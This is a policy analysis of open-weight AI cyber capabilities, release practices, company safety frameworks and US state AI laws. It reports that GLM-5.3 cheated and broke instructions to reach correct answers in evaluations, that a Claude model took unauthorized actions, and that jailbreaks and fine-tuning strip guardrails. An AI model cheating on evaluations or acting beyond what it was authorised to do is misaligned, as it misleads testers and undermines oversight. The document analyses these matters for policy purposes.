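The most detailed figures on GLM-5.3's guardrails come from Anthropic, a competitor. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple attacks got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the attacks, but the finding is consistent with independent results for GLM-5.2. The paper also cites a September assessment by CAISI, which found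 GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 after its release. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular saw the model complete multi-stage attacks, but that in separate evaluations the model broke instructions and cheated to reach correct answers. A tester who doesn't guard against cheating could therefore overrate the model. Z.AI took some precautions in its own hacking tests, such as limiting which websites the model could reach.

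### How far open-weight models trail

The usual way to measure the lag is to find an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one, then count the months between their releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest needed about ten years' experience in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind.

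AISI also put the models in a simulated company network and had them attempt a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

The network result is weaker evidence because AISI has few such simulations and none had active defenders. When a model stalls, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks a particular hacking skill or loses track of a long task. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't try to get the best out of them. It also warns that the result doesn't predict how quickly open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

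A lag measured in months also leaves out differences in price. A full run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could try about 70 times with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI on October 16, gives a second estimate. It puts GLM-5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch measured this with a cybersecurity version of its capabilities index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A combined score can hide large differences between skills, and GLM-5.3 was much closer to the best closed models at reproducing flaws than at exploiting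 them.

If the count starts from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic still compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits by themselves. Both claims can be true because a model can have the same kind of ability but succeed less often. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Anthropic reported 69% for Mythos Preview.

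The next open-weight model closed that gap. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as June's Mythos 5, and AISI encountered no refusals from it. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Mythos 5, but published the weights only in November, a month later. The November date matters more for misuse, because until the weights were public Moonshot could still have filtered requests and closed accounts.

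The lag in general ability is often shorter. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
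| AISI, July | Simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October | Combined hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Better-protected simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 months to release, 5 to weights |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Public tests may overstate how close open-weight models are to closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 general benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers train with well-known tests in mind, or that the answers end up in the training data. This is a good reason to prefer testers who build their own tasks, as AISI did for its simulated networks.

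### What the delay is worth

On these figures, an attacker who can't get past the filters on a closed model usually has to wait four to seven months for an open-weight equivalent. An attacker who can get past them doesn't have to wait that long:

*wait = the shorter of (time to find a jailbreak, time until an open-weight equivalent appears)*

For top specialists, the first quantity may be only days, as Anthropic expected for Fable 5. Guardrails on closed models therefore delay novices and ordinary criminals far more than they delay a well-funded state.

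A delay can still be a lasting advantage, because by the time an open-weight model catches up with an old closed one, defenders may have a better one. If the length of task that models can finish alone doubles every *d* months and open-weight models lag by *L* months, the best closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

*2^(L/d)*

If *d* is 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a four-month lag gives a factor of 1.8 and a seven-month lag gives 2.8. The advantage lasts as long as progress and the lag both continue, but defenders benefit only if they can use the closed models, and sometimes they can't. Axios reported that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because guardrails on American models had blocked its requests.

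Firefox shows what defenders can do with the time. In April 2026, its maker, Mozilla, had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla had fixed roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and the developers' improved methods for directing them.

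Mozilla also had early warning that AI models could exploit the patch gap, the time between a software company publishing the code for a fix and users receiving it. During this gap, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. By October, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how it compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, so that just visiting a web page could let an attacker read files on the visitor's computer.

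| Date in 2026 | Available to attackers | What Firefox's defenders did or learned |
|---|---|---|
| April | No open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview | Mozilla used Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs |
| June | GLM-5.2 | Anthropic showed that published fixes could reveal how to attack the browser |
| August 14 | GLM-5.3, through limited access | Z.AI gave two weeks' notice of the weights |
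| About August 28 | GLM-5.3, with no control by its developer | The head start over this model ended |
| September 17 to October 26 | GLM-5.3 | Every new Firefox version proved vulnerable in Epoch's tests |
| October 27 | GLM-5.3 | Mozilla fixed a second flaw that the latest attacks had needed |

Mozilla had roughly 20 weeks to repair flaws in Firefox between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Attackers can't exploit the flaws it repaired in an up-to-date browser. But Firefox still isn't safe, because software keeps acquiring new flaws and each published fix can reveal one to attackers. To deal with that, a company has to shorten the patch gap. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to send out and getting them to users faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest successful attack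 took 12 hours.

Each attack on Firefox cost about $1,000 in computing, but only after a lot of preparation, and the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole. They also spent about $100,000 on Chrome, which GLM-5.3 never broke into. A more capable open-weight model might, so Chrome's makers should use the time they have to make it more secure.

Z.AI's two-week delay was long enough for a browser with weekly updates to release two new versions. It was too short for many hospitals, factories and public bodies, which may need weeks just to test a fix before installing it. A staged release would do more good if the developer waited until manufacturers had fixed the serious flaws its partners found, and then allowed users time to install the fixes. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or of high severity, including some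 in the Linux kernel.

None of this applies easily to biology. AISI's measurements cover only hacking, and protecting a population against a new virus takes longer than updating a browser. A few months would be enough to extend DNA screening to more suppliers, but not to develop and distribute most vaccines. A delay before dangerous biological abilities become freely available therefore provides less protection, so preventing their release matters more.

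### Licences and hosting platforms

A developer that releases a model's weights can still set legal conditions on their use, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt in *Beyond the Binary* that such conditions do much. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet its open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. A licence can influence a company that has assets and a reputation to lose. The threat of a breach-of-contract claim won't deter a criminal who is willing to break into a hospital, and the developer may never identify them. GLM-5.3 has an MIT licence, which doesn't restrict particular uses.

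Hosting platforms have more practical control. A site such as Hugging Face could check the identity of people who download the most capable models, or remove copies with their guardrails stripped out. Concordia AI and Z.AI consider these platforms the natural place for access controls after release. But their framework cites research showing that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. Developers can mark the weights to make copies recognisable, but a determined person can remove the mark. And if one site takes a model down, people can share it through another.

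The scale of distribution makes this harder. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Downloads aren't a count of users, and few people can run a model with 753 billion parameters on their own equipment. But many can rent it from a hosting service, and a service that keeps logs can look for misuse much as a closed developer does, if it is willing to. Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards or refusals from any provider they used, including Z.AI itself.

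### Restrict, stage or leave free

Özcan and colleagues would allow a developer to publish an advanced model's weights only after showing credible evidence that the risks are manageable. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is sensible for a step nobody can reverse. The rule's main weakness is that a company in one country can publish its weights even if companies elsewhere hold theirs back. By Raschka's figures, if every American developer had kept its weights private, the general lag on December 3 would still have been 93 days, because the best open-weight model was Chinese. If only the Chinese developers had done so, the lag would have been 177 days. An agreement that covered both countries could have extended it further.

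Staging inconveniences honest users less than never releasing the weights, because they still get them eventually. It also lets a developer discover a problem while it can still act, provided it is willing to cancel the release. Z.AI announced the length of its delay in advance, so its staging looked more like a notice period than a test that could stop the release. Under the framework's stricter version, a developer can give vetted researchers lasting access, or limit downloads to approved users, without ever publishing the weights to everyone.

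Others would let developers publish weights freely and focus on strengthening defences. Z.AI argues that open software needs an "open shield", since volunteers who maintain widely used programs may never qualify for restricted models like Mythos. It offers to scan their code with a GLM model. Open weights also give defenders a tool that no company or government can withdraw, whereas Glasswing's defenders lost Mythos 5 overnight in June. An organisation can run an open model on its own machines to investigate an attack, without sending confidential evidence to an AI company.

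Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made the boldest case for this position. He wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights. He expected more attacks, but not a collapse. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month by then, and he saw little evidence of major harm. He added that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since a criminal who can break into Firefox still has to lure people to a web page.

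By October 30, Lambert still largely stood by his view but had become nervous about it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he describes a wave of critical flaws that people had begun to call "Black October", and concedes that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. The wave doesn't prove him wrong, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and a disclosed flaw is often one that somebody is repairing. But his original evidence was weak too. Attackers need time to learn a new tool and prefer to stay hidden, so the lack of much visible harm after one month reveals little about what they are doing.

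In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries more about private use than about any single spectacular exploit. Criminal groups depend on many kinds of work, from breaking in to moving around a victim's network, and a model they run themselves could help with all of it unobserved. If Saxe is right, the harm will be a steady rise in ordinary crime that is hard to trace to any one release. Patching software faster would help against some of these attacks, but not against the use of stolen passwords, which played a part in many of the break-ins Anthropic reported in 2026.

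For models that can hack as well as GLM-5.3, the evidence favours a staged release over a ban, as long as developers hold back the open weights until the important fixes are in place. Defenders gain a lot from such models, and other developers would probably have published something similar within months. The case for a firm limit is stronger for a model that could give novices serious help with a biological weapon, because defenders have much less use for that ability and fewer ways to repair the damage.

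## Companies' own conditions for release: from Anthropic's 2025 safeguards to its 2026 pause

Several developers have already adopted safety frameworks, in which they promise not to release a model that reaches a capability threshold until certain guardrails are in place. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a framework, nine of which set conditions for halting a release.

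Because the pledge is conditional, a company may still release a dangerous model with good enough guardrails. The release decision then depends on two judgements that the company usually makes itself: whether the model has reached the threshold, and whether the guardrails are good enough.

### The pledge applied to Claude Opus 4

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the capability thresholds, or if Anthropic had put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in place. The weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

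The change log in the July 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), records that since October 2024 the company has had to make a positive case that a model is well short of a threshold. This burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive:

| What the tests show | Duty if the company acts only on proof of danger | Duty if the company must show the model is well below the threshold |
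|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the threshold | None | None |
| Inconclusive | None | Add the guardrails |
| Clearly above the threshold | Add the guardrails | Add the guardrails |

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, belonged in the middle row. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold but could not rule this out, so it applied ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and tighter security around the weights. Under the weaker rule, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 without these safeguards while it looked for proof that the model crossed the threshold.

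The security part of the pledge is less impressive. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 standard so that it no longer covered theft of the weights by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that novices were more likely to get help from an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, objects that the exclusion probably covers many people, any of whom an outside hacker might compromise, and infers from the timing that Anthropic couldn't have met the old standard. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the company invited that suspicion by relaxing the standard just before it had to meet it.

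By August 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were in the same position with their most powerful models. The same post found decent published evidence for the filters at OpenAI and especially Anthropic. Google DeepMind's report had almost no information about its safeguards, and xAI's model did not refuse direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. All four companies could claim to have met their own conditions, but outsiders could check that claim only for OpenAI and Anthropic.

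### What the companies promise now

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make much the same promise in different words. The table compares their rules for biology with Anthropic's July 2026 policy. It draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and the 2025 Google DeepMind texts quoted by METR and the AI Lab Watch post.

| Company | What triggers the duty | Who decides | If a competitor is less careful | Open weights |
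|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | Management, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions | It applied the same threshold to gpt-oss |
| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Unclear to outside reviewers | Its own adoption of the measures "may depend" on others | The quoted definition doesn't distinguish open from closed models |
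| Meta | A substantial contribution to a threat scenario, such as a small unskilled group mastering complex laboratory work | The Chief AI Officer, supported by the Director of Alignment and Risk | The table of thresholds makes no exception | An open release is one of five kinds of deployment |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | It keeps its existing protections, but promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | The policy deals with theft of weights, not publication |

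OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta counts only outcomes that people could not bring about without general-purpose AI. Baselines like these avoid the main weakness of judging releases by marginal risk, which is that a rival's release can make the next model look harmless by comparison.

The clauses about competitors bring that weakness back. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The announcement is a useful check, but having stronger safeguards than a developer with almost none requires very little.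 A release like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused nothing in AISI's hacking tests, could trigger such a clause.

None of these companies needs an outside body to agree that its guardrails are sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal group evaluates the safeguards, but management makes the final decision, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, calls it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. At Meta, the two officials who assign a model's risk level also decide whether to approve its release. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. This is a sensible check on using competition as an excuse, but both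 bodies belong to Anthropic.

Meta's rule is the most demanding for open weights, at least on paper. If a model reaches its High threshold, Meta may deploy it only once tested safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" for that kind of deployment, though Meta itself judges whether they have. Read strictly, the rule would forbid the open release of any High model until someone develops guardrails that survive tampering. Meta would also have to update its published risk report before or soon after turning a closed model into an open one.

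### The release pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which had delayed some launches. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as explaining that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports the pause.

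The same essay announced a delay in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. News reports treated the two decisions as one. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a release. So does the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, although the article is mostly about training.

| Decision | What Anthropic held back | Why | Until when |
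|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were not good enough | The filters improve |
| Pretraining delay | Training of the next model | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, or how well it follows human intentions and values | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Limit on internal use | Full use of one frontier model by staff | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring | Not given in the passage Johnson quotes |

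Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the models already on sale. Anthropic had also paused training earlier in the year for reasons other than misuse. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported that pause on September 1 in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

Only the release pause is a direct example of withholding a model because its guardrails against misuse are too weak. It goes further than the Opus 4 decision, in which Anthropic added guardrails and released the model. But in his sentence about the pause, Amodei names neither the models nor a score that the filters must reach. If Anthropic resumes releases, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the filters improved enough or Anthropic changed the standard.

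The pause also appears to have been voluntary. The July policy specifies delays only for models that could automate AI research, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. None of the policy's four thresholds concerns hacking, the danger that many of Fable 5's filters address.

### How people responded

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends such decisions as part of a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies usually then take more interest in those practices. He also argues that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

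Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. This is some evidence that caution need not scare off shareholders, but a single morning's price is a poor guide, and weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption may also have affected it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from economic and social effects. He also grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". In his view, a company that races for the lead to set an example also makes its rivals race. The release pause only partly addresses this objection, because better filters would make the next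 launch safer without slowing the research behind it.

Before the announcement, more than 100 other critics had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days before the protest, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors, a practice that filters against misuse don't address.

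### How far the pledges bind

OpenAI's own pledge was also tested in August. Its framework requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach that threshold in hacking. OpenAI isolated its research computers more strictly and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing used for the monitored activity. It also paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

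The threshold was not the only cause, since OpenAI also cites its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which would have required a response under any policy. Still, a written threshold gave staff a reason to impose expensive measures before the model was finished. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. As with Opus 4, the pledge changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it.

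There is equally concrete evidence that companies have weakened their promises. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own.

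Anthropic now promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. It has no stated duty to wait in a close race against a careless rival, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

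Anthropic argues in its defence that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful one may take the lead. The argument has some force for training, where a company that paused for long could lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. It is weaker for misuse classifiers, which Anthropic can run cheaply and without giving up any research. To its credit, Anthropic promises in its July policy to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, whatever other companies do.

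Meta's new framework is looser in one respect and stricter in another. In its earlier framework, as METR quotes it, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The new one lets development proceed if Meta judges that catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta also made its thresholds easier to reach. The old ones depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while a model now counts as High if it could substantially contribute to one.

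Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that changes this fast, and some revisions have added checks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review of the company's risk reports. However, the board can approve a new version after consulting the trust and publish it on the day it takes effect. Because the company can change its commitments this quickly, they constrain it mainly by making changes embarrassing.

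Outside graders can add to that embarrassment. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to June 3. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Had published a framework |
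|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic got the best grade for its framework, largely because it was the most detailed. A company can therefore gain credit for a well-written policy even after loosening its central promise. The panel also had to rely mostly on public documents and take the companies' statements as true, and its members decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

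The index predates OpenAI's slowdown, Anthropic's release pause and the framework that Z.AI published with Concordia AI in November. Its most important finding for open weights is that four companies had no framework of detailed promises in June. At least three of them (Z.AI, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) publish the weights of leading models.

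## United States law: from California's vetoed SB 1047 to the duties now in force

A law can penalise a company for breaking safety pledges that it could otherwise rewrite at will. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All three require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but none requires the guardrails in that plan to be good enough. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the first version of New York's law would have required that.

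### SB 1047 and the duty of reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This included harm that a model caused or "materially enabled", so the duty would have extended to misuse by other people.

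Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to test whether it could do such harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. The bill would have banned any release that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how good the developer's safety plan was, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with plans for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so following a weak plan exactly would not have been a complete defence.

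Before training a model, the developer also had to have the ability to shut it down. This requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so it did not rule out publishing the weights. However, the duty to prevent critical harm extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, whoever held them. The safety plan had to explain how the developer tested for risks from later changes to the model, including the removal of safeguards.

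Under the bill, someone who altered a model would have counted as a developer only if they fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute and money, so whoever did it would almost never have had duties of their own. The bill was also badly drafted on this point. Read literally, its clause on fine-tuned copies excluded any copy whose fine-tuning cost less than $10 million, which is nearly every copy with its guardrails removed. The legislature almost certainly did not intend that, but a court would have had to decide what the clause meant.

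Developers of open-weight models objected that they would be held responsible for what other people did with copies they could not monitor, repair or recall. The objection has merit because no known guardrail reliably survives fine-tuning. If a model was dangerous enough, the only way to comply might have been to keep its weights private, and a developer could not have known in advance which models a court would consider that dangerous.

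However, the bill required only reasonable care, not perfect safety. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and its cost threshold exempted small projects. The weights of a model that could help a novice kill thousands of people should probably stay private anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

### What the three state laws require

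California's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later. The law, as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), focuses on disclosure. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts most of the duties on "large" ones, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, reviews their adequacy before a release, uses outside testers and protects unreleased model weights. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

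New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 repeat most of this text, including the definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
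| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
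| Guardrails must be adequate | No | No | No |

The last row of the table follows from the law's wording. In California, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches "applying mitigations". A framework with weak guardrails would meet that requirement, though one with none might not. The developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

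These laws therefore make a company's voluntary promise enforceable for as long as the promise stays in its framework. This is an improvement on a pledge that the company can quietly ignore. But it also gives companies a reason to word their promises cautiously, because a promise to "consider" pausing is much harder to break than a promise to pause.

The ban on misleading statements may do more to improve guardrails. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that called its filters robust after its own tests showed they were not could break the law even if it followed its framework.

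Illinois also requires an outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor's main task is to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the duties above, so a developer with a poor plan could still pass the audit by following it.

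The reporting rules in all three laws count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. They do not count a universal jailbreak that a company discovers before anyone uses it. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a theft of weights or a critical failure of controls demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

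Smaller developers face even less pressure. A start-up that trains a frontier model must publish basic information about it, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules. The laws do not cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however dangerous it is.

All three laws exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model they regulate. This avoids the main weakness of marginal-risk comparisons, because a developer can't excuse its model's answers by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same ones.

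### New York's ban on unsafe releases

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June, was much closer to SB 1047. It required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before releasing a frontier model, and prohibited release if it would create such a risk. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

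Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The amended version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the entire earlier article and replaces it with one modelled on California's law. The new article drops the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the ban on unsafe releases.

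The RAISE Act thus lost its ban after the governor signed it but before the date by which developers must now comply. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, around March 19, so the ban may technically have been in force for about a week. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the weaker requirements to pressure from the technology industry, which clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

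### One attack under each law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue publishes the weights of a frontier model. The model refuses dangerous requests, but within a week an outsider removes the refusals and uploads the altered copy. Months later, a group uses that copy to make a chemical weapon that kills 120 people.

The group has committed mass murder, and the stranger may have broken other laws. But neither is a frontier developer, so neither has duties under these statutes. The company does, because all the texts treat making a model available for others to copy and modify as a release. Whether it has broken the law depends on the text and on what its framework promised:

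| Text | The company followed a weak framework | The company skipped a test of altered copies that its framework required |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Breach if it failed to take reasonable care or the release posed an unreasonable risk | The same test, with stronger evidence against the company |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Breach if its safeguards were inappropriate or the release created an unreasonable risk | The same test, with stronger evidence against the company |
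| SB 53 | No breach | Breach, up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act from 2027 | No breach | Breach, up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315 from 2028 | No breach | Breach, up to $1 million for a first violation; an auditor might notice the omission earlier |

The middle column applies if the company published honest documents and reported the attack on time. The company would have to report the deaths as harm from a catastrophic risk, although it might learn from the news that its model was involved. The stranger's changes would probably not count as an "unauthorized" modification, since open-weight licences generally permit changes to the model.

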